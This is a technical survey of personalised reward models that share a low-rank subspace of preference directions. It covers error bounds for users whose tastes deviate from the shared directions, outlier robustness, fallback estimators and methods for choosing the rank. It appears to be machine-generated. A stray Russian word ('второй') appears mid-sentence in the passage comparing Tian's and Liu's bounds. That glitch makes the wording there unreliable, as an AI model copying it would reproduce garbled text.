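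All of these users' rewards are combinations of the same thirteen features, so 32 directions are enough to represent every user. Any misfit comes from features the network learned poorly, not from a user who cares about something outside those thirteen. In another test, Barreto and colleagues drew the raters and the new users from populations with different probabilities of liking a feature. This mismatch reduced the accuracy of the personalised model, but it reduced the accuracy of a single model for all users much more. The mismatch changed how common each combination of tastes was, but no user had a taste outside the thirteen features. The accuracies are also averages over the 500 users, so they do not show the accuracy for the worst-fit user.

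A third test comes closer to the case of a user with a residual. The researchers used existing reward models as simulated users, eight on one dataset and ten on another. They trained on all but one and fitted a head for the remaining one from 50 answers. They kept only the examples on which at least three models disagreed with the majority. In most cases the reward-feature model matched or beat both the single model and a version of the single model with only its last layer refitted.

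Directions learned from seven or nine reward models are not guaranteed to express the preferences of another, so the result suggests that shared directions can transfer to a user who was not designed to fit them. But each reward model reflects the averaged preferences of many people, so the models probably differ less than individuals do. The test also did not measure the residual, so we cannot tell how much of the remaining error it caused.

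### Learning the subspace without exact sharing

Liu and colleagues drop the assumption of exact sharing. User u's true parameters differ from the starting model's by a d₁ × d₂ matrix Θ_u, which is unrestricted except for a limit on its size. Their method, P-ShareLoRA, approximates Θ_u by BW_u, where B (d₁ × k) is the shared adapter factor and W_u (k × d₂) is the personal one. When d₂ = 1 and the reward is linear in the embedding, B is V and W_u is the user's head. Placing the matrices Θ_u side by side gives a matrix Θ, whose singular values define the tail energy as before.

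The population's average squared residual is b̄ = tail energy/N. The strength of its weakest direction is λ_k = σ_k²/N, which is small when few users express one of the k directions.

The first theorem compares the learned subspace with the best one. Its distance measure is zero when the two coincide and √k when they are perpendicular. With probability at least 1 − δ,

distance² ≤ c [ log(M/δ)/(Nnλ_k) + √b̄/λ_k ],

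where c is a constant. For P-ShareLoRA, log(M/δ) is of order k(d₁ + Nd₂), up to a logarithmic factor. It would be of order Nk(d₁ + d₂) with a separate adapter for each user, and Nd₁d₂ if each user had a full matrix.

The proof has four steps:

1. Replacing every Θ_u by its best rank-k approximation lowers the log-likelihood per comparison by at most a multiple of √b̄, averaged over users.
2. P-ShareLoRA maximises the likelihood over all rank-k models, so its fit is at least as good as this approximation. Its predicted probabilities must therefore be close to the true ones on average.
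3. If the probabilities are close, the parameters are close too.
4. By the Davis-Kahan theorem, a standard result on how errors in a matrix rotate its singular subspaces, the squared distance is at most the squared parameter error divided by σ_k².

The second term, √b̄/λ_k, does not shrink with more data. Some persistent error is real, because a likelihood fit can tilt the shared directions to compensate for residuals, but the square root probably overstates it. Step 1 uses the largest possible change in log-probability, which is proportional to the error in the margin, whereas the expected change in the Bradley-Terry model is at most an eighth of the squared error. A term of order b̄ therefore looks achievable, though Liu and colleagues do not prove this. It would be ten times smaller when b̄ = 0.01.

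### The bound for one user

The main theorem bounds each user's value gap by a constant times

√( log(M/δ)/(Nnλ_k) + (kd₂ + log(N/δ))/n + √b̄/λ_k + b_u ).

| Term | Source of the error | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| log(M/δ)/(Nnλ_k) | Sampling noise in the shared subspace | More users, up to a point, and more comparisons per user |
| (kd₂ + log(N/δ))/n | Noise in the user's own head | More comparisons from this user |
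| √b̄/λ_k | The effect of all users' residuals on the shared subspace | A smaller average residual or a stronger weakest direction |
| b_u | The user's own residual | Shared directions that fit this user better |

Adding users reduces the first term only up to a point. Since log(M/δ) is of order k(d₁ + Nd₂), the term splits into kd₁/(Nnλ_k), which vanishes as N grows, and kd₂/(nλ_k), which doesn't depend on N. The second part and the head term are small if d₂ = 1, but an actual adapter can have a large head. For example, with a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix and k = 8, each user has 32,768 personal weights.

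With unlimited comparisons, only the last two terms of the bound remain. In the earlier population, 99 users have the vector (1, 0) and one has (0, 1). With k = 1, b̄ = 0.01 and λ₁ = 0.99, so √b̄/λ₁ is 0.10. The bound is 0.32 times the constant for each of the 99 users and 1.05 times the constant for the user with (0, 1).

The 99 users fit the shared direction perfectly, but their bound is not zero because one other user deviates. Doubling the length of that user's vector would double √b̄ and everyone's third term. Each user's guarantee therefore depends on the residuals of all the others. A lone deviating user matters less in a larger population, since their contribution to √b̄ is √(b_u/N). But if a fixed share of users deviate, the term stays the same size as more users join.

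The actual harm to the 99 users can be much smaller than the guarantee allows. If the two features vary independently and equally in the comparisons, the best-fitting direction with unlimited data is still the first axis, and the 99 users lose nothing.

The third term can also grow when developers add a direction. In the population of 90, 9 and 1 users, going from one direction to two lowers b̄ from 0.10 to 0.01 but also lowers λ_k from 0.90 to 0.09, so √b̄/λ_k rises from 0.35 to 1.11. The nine users who care about formality now have no residual, but the bound gets worse for the 90 users who already fitted the one-direction model.

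### How averaging removes b_u

Liu and colleagues also bound the value gap averaged over all users. This bound has the first three terms of the individual bound but not b_u.

To derive it, they average the individual bounds. The average of square roots is at most the square root of the average, so they can replace b_u with its mean, b̄. When λ_k√b̄ ≤ 1, b̄ is no larger than the third term, √b̄/λ_k, so they can drop the b̄ term by slightly increasing the constant. An appendix states this condition as a minimum number of users, N ≥ λ_k² × tail energy, though one symbol there seems to be misprinted. The condition always holds for reward vectors of length at most one.

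The deviating user therefore affects the averaged bound only through the tail energy. In the population of 99 and one, the average of the 100 individual bounds is 0.33 times the constant, only slightly more than the 0.32 for a user who fits perfectly. The other population, in which every user has a squared residual of 0.01, has the same singular values and the same averaged bound. However, its worst individual bound is only 0.33 times the constant, compared with 1.05 times in the population of 99 and one.

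### How many comparisons the bound requires

From the averaged bound, Liu and colleagues conclude that a user needs a number of comparisons of order

k(d₁ + Nd₂)/(Nε) × log(N/δ)

to bring the average value gap down to ε plus a bias of b̄^(1/4). This does not follow from their theorem. The comparisons n appear in a denominator under a square root, so an error of ε requires n to grow as 1/ε². Halving the error takes four times as many comparisons, not twice as many. The stated bias does include the square root, since b̄^(1/4) is the square root of √b̄, but the stated number of comparisons does not. A rate of 1/ε would be correct for the squared value gap.

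The formula also omits the factor 1/λ_k. For reward vectors of length at most one, λ_k is at most 1/k, so with ten directions this factor is at least ten. Park and colleagues' diversity assumption makes λ_k about 1/k, which accounts for the extra factor of k in the first term of their bound.

The error in ε matters less for the comparison with other methods, because Liu and colleagues also quote the rates for full fine-tuning and exact sharing with 1/ε. Sharing still has the advantage when d₁ is much larger than k. The bias is more of a concern because it scales with the fourth root of b̄, so b̄ has to fall by a factor of 10,000 to reduce the bias by a factor of ten.

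### What the individual bound assumes

Liu and colleagues assume that the reward changes smoothly with the parameters, with bounded gradient and curvature, so a small parameter error cannot cause a large reward error. Step 3 of the subspace proof requires different parameters to lead to noticeably different choices, which smoothness does not ensure. For example, a reward function that did not depend on its parameters would be smooth, but comparisons would provide no information about them. In the linear model, the step is sound if the compared responses differ in enough ways, but for a neural network it is an extra assumption.

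They also assume uniform concentration, which requires that, once the sample is large enough, the average squared difference between two reward functions' margins in the sample is at least 0.9 times its expected value, for all pairs of reward functions in the class at once. The proof applies this assumption to a single user's comparisons. In the linear model, the assumption cannot hold with fewer than d comparisons, because some change to the reward vector would then leave every margin in the sample unchanged. Park and colleagues make a similar assumption and put the required number of comparisons at order d for linear representations, up to logarithmic factors.

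This restriction is serious because, with d = 4,096, the individual guarantee covers only users who have answered thousands of comparisons, while the average user in the PRISM split mentioned earlier answered fewer than four. A user with thousands of answers could also be fitted separately, without the shared model. The restriction may come from the proof technique. Once the shared subspace is frozen, a new user's fit can vary only within k dimensions, so on the order of k comparisons might be enough.

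The proof for pessimistic policy selection also has a problem. Liu and colleagues consider all reward parameters within a certain radius of the fitted ones, and the proof needs the true parameters to be among them. But they set the radius using the smallest residual of any user, so the true parameters may lie outside it for users with larger residuals. The proof as written therefore does not fully support the bound for users whose b_u is large. Using each user's own b_u in the radius would repair this step and lead to a bound of the same form, but developers could not compute that radius in practice because they do not know b_u.

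### The Reddit summarisation experiment

Liu and colleagues tested P-ShareLoRA on a dataset of human choices between summaries of Reddit posts. They used the five labellers with the most comparisons, taking 5,373 comparisons from each for training and 1,238 for validation. They compared it with one adapter for everybody, a separate adapter for each labeller, and the shared-representation method of Park and colleagues, with the first 70% of the network's layers frozen and shared.

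On Llama-3 8B, the best version of P-ShareLoRA predicted 74.65% of choices, compared with 73.25% for what the researchers call the state of the art. On GPT-J 6B, the figures were 66.93% and 66.13%. Both of these best versions began by training one adapter on everyone's data, briefly for Llama-3 and for longer on GPT-J. The version without this phase did less well, so the starting point matters as well as the shared factor.

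The gains are small. With 6,190 validation comparisons in total, sampling error alone gives each accuracy a standard error of about 0.6 percentage points. The main results include only averages over the five labellers, so an average gain of 1.4 points could mean that all five gained equally, or that four gained 3 points each and the fifth lost 5.

The setting also differs from the one that motivates sharing, because each of these labellers supplied thousands of comparisons. The researchers chose them for how much data they had provided, not for unusual preferences. The experiment supports the claim that a shared factor can help on average, but it does not test how a labeller's accuracy depends on b_u.

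## What sharing costs a user who deviates: upper and lower bounds

Each guarantee so far is an upper bound on the error of one particular method, and a better method might avoid part of that error. To know how much a deviating user must lose, we also need a lower bound that holds for every method. *Learning from Similar Linear Representations* (Tian, Gu and Feng, 2023) proves both kinds of bound for users whose reward vectors lie near a shared subspace but not in it. It works mainly with linear regression, where each answer is a noisy numerical score instead of a choice between two responses.

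### Deviation level and outlier share

In the model, each user has a k-dimensional subspace that contains the user's reward vector θ_u. Most users conform, meaning that their subspaces all lie within a distance h of one central subspace. The central subspace is chosen to make h, the deviation level, as small as possible. The distance between two subspaces is the sine of the largest angle between them. It is 0 when they coincide and 1 when one contains a direction perpendicular to all of the other.

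The remaining users, a fraction ε of the population, are outliers. Their data can be anything, and the method receives no labels identifying them.

Many k-dimensional subspaces contain a given user's reward vector. If we choose the one closest to the central subspace for each user, the distance between the two subspaces is √b_u/‖θ_u‖, the length of the residual divided by the length of the reward vector. The deviation level is then the Kolmogorov width of the users' vectors after scaling each to length one, so users with longer vectors no longer have more influence on it. The user with the vector (1.0, 0.5, 1.2), whose taste for humor lies outside the first two coordinates, deviates by 1.2/1.64 = 0.73.

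We can often describe the same population in two ways. Suppose again that 99 users have the vector (1, 0), one has (0, 1), and k = 1. If we count everyone as conforming, the central direction has to lie halfway between the two vectors, and h is 0.71. If we count the last user as an outlier, h is 0 and ε is 0.01. The second description gives the 99 users a much better guarantee but does not cover the last user.

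Like Park and colleagues, Tian and colleagues require the conforming users to make use of all k directions, so that λ_k is at least of order 1/k for vectors of length one.

### The spectral method and its error

Tian and colleagues propose a method with four steps:

1. Fit each user's reward vector from that user's data alone.
2. Shorten the longest fitted vectors to a common maximum length, so that a few outliers cannot dominate. Developers set this length from an upper limit on ε.
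3. Take the first k singular directions of the matrix of fitted vectors as the shared subspace, and fit each user's head within it.
4. Refit each user's full d-dimensional vector, with a penalty on its distance from the vector found in step 3.

For reward vectors of length about one, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the largest error ‖θ̂_u − θ_u‖ among conforming users is with high probability at most

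min{ √(dk/(Nn)) + √(k/n) + h + √(εk), √(d/n) }.

The first term, √(dk/(Nn)), is the error in the learned subspace, and the second, √(k/n), is the error in the user's own head. Outliers can pull the subspace away from the conforming users, which adds √(εk). The deviation level h is added directly, and more data does not reduce it. The error of fitting the user alone is √(d/n), and the method's error is never more than a constant factor above this.

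The full theorem multiplies h by a factor between 1 and √k. The factor is close to 1 when the users' residuals have similar strength in all the directions they occupy.

The lower bound has nearly the same form. Whatever method the developers use, there is a population with the given h and ε in which, with probability at least 1/10, some conforming user has an error of at least a constant times

min{ √(dk/(Nn)) + √(k/n) + h + εk/√n, √(d/n) }.

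Without outliers, the upper and lower bounds agree up to logarithmic factors and the factor on h, so the spectral method is close to the best possible in the worst case.

No method can remove h, even if the developers already know the central subspace exactly. A user's residual can still point in any of the d − k perpendicular directions, and if other users' residuals are unrelated to it, its direction can be learned only from this user's answers. Ignoring the residual adds an error of up to h, while estimating it adds an error of about √(d/n). A method can choose the smaller error, but it cannot avoid both.

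Tian and colleagues also prove a version of the upper bound that includes each user's own residual, so someone else's deviation only partly affects the bound for a user who fits well. Without outliers, two of its terms do not shrink as n grows: √b_u and a term for the effect of all residuals on the shared subspace. The второй term is at most √(k·b̄), where b̄ is the average squared residual. The corresponding term in the bound by Liu and colleagues scales with the fourth root of b̄. If one user among 10,000 has a squared residual of 1 and the rest have none, √b̄ is 0.01 and the fourth root is 0.1. The sharper bound applies only to regression and requires more than d answers from each user.

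### How much deviation makes sharing worse than fitting alone

Suppose d = 400, k = 4, N = 1,000 and n = 1,000, with no outliers and all constants and logarithms set to one. Fitting a user alone gives an error of √(400/1,000) = 0.63. With sharing, the subspace contributes 0.04 and the head 0.06, so the error is about 0.10 + h. Sharing therefore helps when h is below about 0.53.

At that point the residual makes up 28% of the squared length of the user's reward vector, so a user in this example can deviate quite a lot before sharing stops helping. If the factor on h takes its largest value, √k = 2, the break-even point falls to 0.26. The user with the vector (1.0, 0.5, 1.2) is at 0.73, which is above the break-even point in both cases.

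Recruiting more users barely changes the break-even point. Even with unlimited users, only the 0.04 disappears, and the break-even point rises to 0.57. Collecting more answers per user has a much larger effect and lowers the break-even point, so a user who supplies more data would be better off with a separate model at a smaller deviation. With n = 10,000, fitting alone has an error of 0.20 and sharing has an error of 0.03 + h, so sharing stops helping at h = 0.17.

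The subspace error and the deviation both scale with the length of a user's reward vector, while the error from fitting each user alone does not. Users with weak preferences, whose vectors are short, therefore gain more from sharing. Tian and colleagues simulated ten users whose vectors ranged in length from 0.5 to 5 and found that the errors of the sharing methods rose almost in proportion to length, with a correlation of about 0.98.

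### What outliers get, and what they cost the others

No method can guarantee anything for an outlier whose data are truly arbitrary, for example because an attacker wrote them. The more relevant case here is a user who answers honestly according to a linear reward unrelated to the shared subspace. The spectral method guarantees this user an error of order √(d/n), the same order as fitting alone, so sharing does the user little harm but has no guaranteed benefit. The lower bound shows that no method can guarantee the worst-fit user a better rate when such outliers are possible.

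The upper and lower bounds give different estimates of how much outliers increase the error for conforming users. With ε = 0.01 in the running example, the upper bound adds √(εk) = 0.20 to each conforming user's error, while the lower bound adds only εk/√n = 0.0013. The gap widens with more data because only the lower bound's term shrinks.

A second method by Tian and colleagues narrows this gap. It fits a separate k-dimensional subspace for each user and penalises its distance from a central one, then applies the same final step as the spectral method. Its outlier term, εk^(3/2)·√(d/n), is 0.05 in the example and does shrink with more data, but its other terms depend more heavily on k. With 1% outliers, its bound is 0.26 + 2h, compared with 0.30 + h for the spectral method, so its bound is lower only when h is below about 0.05. Tian and colleagues left open which method achieves the best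 possible error when there are outliers.

### Falling back on the user's own data

Step 4 of the spectral method protects against large deviations. Its penalty is proportional to the distance from the shared fit rather than the squared distance, so it works like a threshold. Suppose a user's answers cover all d directions evenly, and let τ be the strength of the penalty. If the user's own fit is within τ of the shared fit, the method returns the shared fit. Otherwise, it starts from the user's own fit and moves a distance τ towards the shared one. For example, if τ = 0.6 and the two fits are 1.5 apart, the final estimate is 0.6 from the user's own fit and 0.9 from the shared fit.

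The estimate is therefore never more than τ from the one fitted to the user's data alone. Since τ is of order √(d/n), the total error is too. If τ equals the error of the user's own fit, the fallback can still double that error.

In simulations with 50 users, a model that forced everyone into the same subspace did clearly better than fitting each user separately at h = 0, but worse by h = 0.8. Both methods with the fallback beat separate fitting at small h and did about as well at large h. When 2% or more of the users were outliers, these two methods also matched separate fitting on the outliers.

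However, the theorem guarantees the fallback only when n is at least a constant times d + log N, and the constant is large and unspecified. Even the running example, with 1,000 answers for 400 dimensions, might not meet this requirement. With a 4,096-dimensional embedding and tens or hundreds of comparisons per user, the theorem gives no guarantee. One user's data then do not determine a reward vector, so there is no reliable individual fit to fall back on, and the first step of the spectral method fails for the same reason.

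Developers can drop this requirement if they don't need the error to stay below √(d/n). For the penalised-subspace method, Tian and colleagues show that on the order of k + log N answers per user are then enough, and that a new user who joins after training needs only about k. But the error bound then includes an uncapped √k·h term, so a user with a large residual can have a much larger error than the bound gives at h = 0. This applies to personalised reward models with little data per user.

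A test on smartphone recordings also fell outside the theorem's range. The task was to tell sitting and lying from walking and standing, using 561 features. Each of the 30 volunteers supplied at most 409 observations, half of them for training, so n was well below d. Fitting each volunteer alone misclassified 1.66% of the test observations on average. The spectral method misclassified 1.85% with five shared directions and 1.47% with ten, so its fallback did not prevent a slightly worse result than fitting alone when it used five. The penalised-subspace method did better than fitting alone in both cases, misclassifying 1.33% with five and 1.25% with ten. These averages do not show the error for the worst-fit volunteer.

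### From regression to binary choices

The Bradley-Terry model is a logistic regression on the difference Δ between the two responses' embeddings. Tian and colleagues prove that both of their upper bounds carry over to logistic regression, including the guarantee for outliers who answer according to some linear reward. The result needs additional conditions:

- The sample size must be at least of order k(d + log N), although they note that d + log N is enough for the spectral method. With d = 4,096 and k = 10, the larger requirement is about 41,000 comparisons per user, before constants.
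- Choices must not be almost deterministic. When a user picks one response with a probability close to 1, the choice reveals little about the exact size of the margin.
- As in regression, the differences Δ must vary in every direction of the embedding. If responses almost never differ in some direction, comparisons cannot show how much a user cares about it.

The lower bound is proven only for regression. It probably holds for binary choices as well, because the proof relies mainly on similar reward vectors producing data that are hard to tell apart, which is also true in the Bradley-Terry model. For pairwise comparisons, then, the cost h is proven to be sufficient, but there is no proof yet that it is necessary.

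### Two ways to let a user leave the subspace

The spectral method learns a fixed subspace and then corrects each user's vector. Other methods allow for deviation while they learn the shared directions. *How Fine-Tuning Allows for Effective Meta-Learning* (Chua, Lei and Lee, 2021) models user u's reward vector as (V + D_u)w_u, where V contains the shared directions and D_u is the user's own adjustment to them, of size at most h. Training looks for the V from which every user can reach a good model with a small adjustment, which may differ from the V that predicts best when it stays fixed.

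For a new user with n₀ answers, the deviation adds about h√(d/n₀) to the squared error in the linear bound. The error itself therefore grows by the geometric mean of h and √(d/n₀), which is at least the smaller of the two. With h = 0.1 and √(d/n₀) = 0.63, the deviation adds 0.25 to the error in this bound, but only 0.1 in the spectral method's bound.

Chua and colleagues also construct a population in which fixed directions don't help. Each reward vector has a shared part and a personal part. The shared part lies in k directions among features that hardly differ between responses, while the personal part uses k other features that differ a lot. The personal part is the shorter vector but has the larger effect on the answers. A model with k fixed directions therefore learns the features of the personal part and drops the shared part, even with unlimited data from unlimited users. A new user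 has to learn the shared part from scratch, and in the worst case no method that starts from these directions has a better error rate than fitting alone. The adjustable method keeps the shared part in V, leaves the personal part to the adjustment, and achieves a faster rate.

The example depends on the choice of rank, though. All the reward vectors lie in a subspace of dimension 2k, so a model with 2k fixed directions could represent every user exactly. The failure comes from using too few directions and choosing them by how well they predict typical answers.

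They also bound the excess loss for logistic regression, but only averaged over new users, so the bound gives no guarantee for the worst-fit user. It requires at least on the order of d answers from each new user, and demanding 95% confidence multiplies the bound by 20.

*Adaptive and Robust Multi-Task Learning* (Duan and Wang, 2022) keeps the shared directions V and adds a personal term δ_u for each user, so the user's vector is V w_u + δ_u. Training penalises the size of δ_u. The penalty can range from zero, which fits every user separately, to infinity, which forces every user to stay in the shared subspace. Developers can choose a value in between, for example by cross-validation.

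Tian and colleagues compare the bounds for these methods when reward vectors have length about one and there are no outliers. The break-even values below come from applying their formulas to the running example, again without constants and logarithms.

| Method | Error from deviation | Upper limit on the total error | Sharing helps until h is about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral method | h, at worst √k·h | √(d/n) = 0.63 | 0.53, at worst 0.26 |
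| Penalised subspaces | √k·h | √(d/n) = 0.63 | 0.21 |
| Adjusted directions | √(kh)·(d/n)^(1/4) | √(d/n) = 0.63 | 0.07 |
| Penalised personal term | k·h | k√(d/n) = 2.53 | 0.11 |

These rankings compare proven error bounds, and the methods may rank differently in practice. The bound for the method with a penalised personal term allows four times the error of fitting alone, but in simulations by Tian and colleagues the method did about as well as fitting alone when h was large. It did much worse on outliers, whom its theory does not cover. The method with adjusted directions was slightly better than fitting alone at small h and got worse as h grew.

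The penalised personal term also needs the most data. Tian and colleagues give its requirement as k²(d + log N) answers per user, which is more than 6,000 in the running example.

### A personal part with few non-zero entries

All these guarantees need at least about d answers per user because the residual can point in any direction. Pal, Varshney and colleagues, in *Sample-Efficient Personalization*, reduce this number by restricting the residual. They write the user's vector as

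θ_u = V w_u + s_u,

where the personal part s_u has at most q non-zero entries. A user can deviate by any amount, but only in a few coordinates of the embedding. The model stores k weights and q entries for each user, instead of d numbers.

Their algorithm repeats three updates. It improves each s_u by gradient steps and sets all small entries to zero, then refits each head w_u by least squares, and finally refits the shared directions to everyone's data. The proof that this recovers both parts relies on several conditions:

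- Only a limited share of users may have a non-zero personal entry in any one coordinate. If the k directions are about equally strong, the limit is of order 1/k², or 6% for k = 4 before constants. A taste that many users have in common would itself form a shared direction, and the data could not show which part it belongs to.
- Each shared direction must be spread over many coordinates. If conciseness had its own coordinate and was also a shared direction, a user's liking for it could belong to either part.
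- No user's head may be much longer than the others, and the heads must cover all k directions.
- The algorithm must start near the true shared subspace. A preliminary estimate from the data's moments can provide such a start, although in practice Pal and colleagues typically start at random.
- The answers must be numerical scores with Gaussian noise, and the embedding's coordinates must be independent Gaussian variables.

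Under these conditions, each user needs on the order of k³ + q answers, and all users together need about qdk⁴. For d = 4,096, k = 4 and q = 10, this is about 74 answers per user and 10.5 million in total, which would take about 140,000 users. With k = 10, each user needs about 1,000. The k³ term may come from the proof, since Pal and colleagues expect a number proportional to k + q to be enough in principle.

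In the running example, with q = 10, their bound gives a new user an error of about 0.53, however large the personal part is. Most of this error comes from terms that grow with k³. It is only slightly better than the worst-case error of 0.63 for a user with an unrestricted residual when h is large. The lower bound by Tian and colleagues still holds, but it concerns residuals that can point in any direction, whereas here the user's answers only have to identify a few coordinates and their values.

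Whether real preferences have this form depends on the embedding. Rotating the embedding's coordinates leaves b_u and h unchanged, but it can turn a personal part with one non-zero entry into one with thousands. In the earlier three-coordinate example, humour had its own coordinate, so a personal part with one non-zero entry could express it. If a learned embedding spreads humour over 2,000 coordinates, the same taste needs q = 2,000, and the advantage over fitting the user alone largely disappears. The method has no proven fallback for such a user, and its guarantee does not extend to binary choices.

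## Choosing the rank

The results so far are for a fixed number of shared directions, k, but developers have to choose k. Each added direction shrinks some users' residuals but adds one more weight to estimate for every user, including those whose residuals it doesn't shrink.

### The trade-off when the directions are known

Of the 100 users from before, 90 care only about conciseness, nine only about formality and one only about humour. Suppose developers already know these three axes, and each user gives n = 50 numerical answers with noise of variance one. Suppose also that the questions cover the three features evenly enough that a user's preference for one does not affect the estimate of their preference for another. Each estimated weight then adds 1/n = 0.02 to a user's expected squared error.

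| Rank | Average residual | Cost of the weights | Average error | Worst-fit user's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 1.02 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 1.04 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

A developer who minimises the average error picks rank 2, where the average is 0.01 lower than at rank 3. However, this leaves the user who likes humour with an error of 1.04 instead of 0.06. The third direction would remove an error of 1 from that user but add 0.02 to each of the 100 users, which is 2 in total.

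In general, including direction j lowers the average error only if σ_j²/N is larger than 1/n. When users have vectors of length one on separate axes, σ_j²/N is the share of users with that taste, so with 50 answers per user, dropping every taste that fewer than 2% of users hold lowers the average error. Because the threshold is a share, the same rule would drop a taste that 10,000 people hold in a population of a million. Stronger preferences count for more. If the humour user's vector had length 1.5, σ_3² would be 2.25 and rank 3 would have the lower average error. Rank 3 would also have the lower average error with more than 100 answers per user, even if tastes stayed the same.

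Choices between two responses carry less information than numerical scores. In the Bradley-Terry model, with embedding differences on the same scale, estimating each weight adds at least 4/n to the error, because the variance of a binary choice is at most 1/4. With 50 comparisons per user, the break-even share is at least 8%, so the nine users who care about formality are barely enough to justify a separate direction.

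### When the third direction has to be learned

The case for rank 3 depended on developers knowing the humour axis. Suppose instead they have to find all the directions in an embedding with d = 40 coordinates, using questions that cover the coordinates evenly. Fitting the directions and heads together by least squares then gives the same result as fitting each user separately and then taking the singular value decomposition of the fitted vectors.

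A standard result on large random matrices implies that this decomposition can detect a direction only if its squared singular value exceeds roughly √(dN)/n, which is 1.26 here. Formality, at 9, is well above this limit, but humour, at 1, is below it. The third learned direction is therefore mostly noise, and the humour user's error stays near 1. Adding this direction also raises the average user's error by about 0.05 instead of 0.02, because the fit selects the direction in which the noise is largest. So with 100 users, rank 3 is clearly worse than rank 2 on average and does little for the worst-fit user.

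A larger population changes this, even if the share of users who like humour stays at 1%. The figures below leave out the error in learning the first two directions, which is the same at ranks 2 and 3.

| Users | Users who like humour | Their error at rank 3 | Average error at rank 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | near 1 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.3 | 0.07 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.08 | 0.06 |

At rank 2, the error is 1.04 for users who like humour and 0.05 on average, whatever the population size. With 10,000 users, rank 3 is again far better for this minority, but rank 2 still has the lower average error. Recruiting more people will not change that, because the two ranks have the same average error when the minority is 2% of users, and that threshold depends only on the number of answers per user.

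The same difficulty appears in the theorems from the earlier sections through λ_k, the strength of the weakest direction, which falls to 0.01 at rank 3. Going from rank 2 to rank 3 makes the subspace's sampling error at least nine times larger in Liu and colleagues' bound. It also breaks Tian and colleagues' diversity condition. Their theory describes this population better at rank 2, with the humour user as an outlier. The guarantee for that user is then the error of fitting their data alone, a squared error of d/n = 0.8.

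### Selecting on held-out averages

Bose and colleagues choose the rank by cross-validation. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* tests 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20 directions. Accuracy peaks at twelve on PRISM and at eight on the Reddit summaries and PersonalLLM, a dataset of simulated users. Accuracy falls slightly with more directions than that. The paper concludes that a few directions are enough to capture the diversity of a population, and that the number can stay fixed as the population grows.

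The example above supports the second conclusion for average error, but not for every user. The rank that minimizes average error can stay the same while the number of users it fits badly grows with the population. Each PersonalLLM user mixes the scores of ten reward models, and eight directions cannot exactly reproduce ten unrelated reward functions. But the ten models may overlap, and the search tried no rank between eight and twelve, so the result does not show whether rank 8 fits any user badly.

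The researchers also report that PRISM users are spread across all the learned directions when each user is assigned to their dominant one. This is weak evidence of a good fit, because each user's weights are positive and sum to one, so even a user whose tastes are far from every direction has a dominant one.

Average accuracy barely changes when an extra direction helps only a small minority of users. If the direction raises accuracy from 50% to 62% for 1% of users and changes nothing for the rest, overall accuracy rises by 0.12 percentage points. That is less than the standard deviation of the variational model's accuracy on PRISM, which was 0.3 points across five random seeds. That model's accuracy measure also pools all comparisons, so users who answer fewer of them count for less.

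Held-out selection does have a standard guarantee for the average. If developers compare R ranks on m independent comparisons, the accuracy of the chosen rank is, with probability at least 1 − δ, within

2√(log(2R/δ)/(2m))

of the best candidate's. For five ranks and the roughly 5,700 held-out comparisons from new PRISM users, this is about four percentage points at 95% confidence. The true margin is probably wider, since comparisons from the same person are not independent. The guarantee does not limit any individual's error.

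Because the average declines only slightly beyond the peak, developers could choose the largest rank whose average is within a stated tolerance of the best, instead of the rank with the best average. In the example with known axes, a tolerance of 0.01 is enough to select rank 3. This reverses the usual practice of preferring the smaller of two models that perform about equally well. The rule is an unproven proposal, and it helps only if enough people share the extra taste for the model to learn it.

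### Cutting off small singular values

The theory of Tian and colleagues initially assumes that k is known. To estimate it, they take the first two steps of the spectral method, which give a matrix of fitted vectors no longer than R. They then count how many of its singular values, divided by √N, are at least

T₁√((d + log N)/n) + T₂R√ε̄,

where ε̄ is an upper limit on the outlier share. They set T₁ = 0.5 and T₂ = 0.25 in their experiments and suggest cross-validation as a general way to choose them.

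With no outliers, the rule keeps a direction if σ_j²/N is at least about 0.25(d + log N)/n. In the 40-dimensional example, this threshold is 0.22, so the rule keeps only conciseness and drops formality along with humour. In the previous section's running example, with d = 400 and 1,000 answers from each of 1,000 users, the threshold is 0.10. If users have vectors of length one on separate axes, the rule would drop any taste that fewer than about a tenth of them hold. Adding users raises the threshold slightly because of the log N term.

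The cut-off has to exclude both noise and the small deviations of conforming users, which would otherwise count as separate directions. A lower cut-off would be enough for noise alone, which produces values of σ_j²/N of only about 0.003 in the running example if the questions cover all coordinates evenly.

A consistency theorem shows that the rule finds the true k with high probability if all k directions are strong, deviations are small compared with √(d/n), and each user gives at least on the order of k(d + log N) answers. In effect, the theorem treats a weak taste as a deviation, so it guarantees the correct number of strong directions but not how well the model fits people with weak tastes.

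For those people, Tian and colleagues rely on the fallback in their methods, which still works if the estimated rank is wrong. A 5% minority in the running example would then have an error of about 0.63, compared with roughly 0.1 if the model kept their direction. LoRe has no such fallback, so using the cut-off in LoRe would leave these users with their whole residual.

In simulations with 50 users and five or ten true directions, the estimated rank was very close to the true rank when deviations were small. But all the true directions were about equally strong, with an average squared strength of 1.33 per user, compared with a limit of about 0.14 without outliers. The simulations therefore show that the rule finds directions well above the limit, but they do not test how it treats a taste that few users hold.

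The best rank also depends on whether the method lets users leave the shared subspace. On the smartphone recordings, both methods with a fallback had their lowest average error at ten directions. The error of a method that forced all volunteers into one subspace kept falling, from 1.62% at five directions to 1.42% at ten and 1.36% at fifteen. The differences beyond ten directions are small, but the pattern makes sense because a model without a fallback can fit an unusual volunteer only by adding directions.

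### Fixing the rank in advance

A developer can also set k to the same value, such as eight, for every dataset. The model then drops the tastes that rank ninth or lower in total squared strength, so it can drop a user's direction because other people joined. Suppose k is fixed at 2 and 20 new users who care only about citations join the original population. The squared singular values become 90, 20, 9 and 1, and the model drops the formality direction, although the nine users who care about formality have not changed their preferences.

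When two directions at the cut-off are almost equally strong, chance can decide which one the model keeps, even if the rank is fixed. Tantipongpipat and colleagues illustrate this with two groups whose data lie on perpendicular axes. When they repeatedly drew new samples from the same distribution, ordinary PCA at rank 1 favored one group in some samples and the other in the rest, while fair PCA captured equal variance for both groups each time. Developers can check for this by refitting the model on resampled users and seeing whether the same people lose their direction.

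### Selecting for the worst-fit users

If developers chose the rank that minimizes the largest error for any user, they would choose rank 3 in the example with known axes. With real data, they have to estimate each user's error from a few held-out comparisons, and the largest estimate is often high only by chance.

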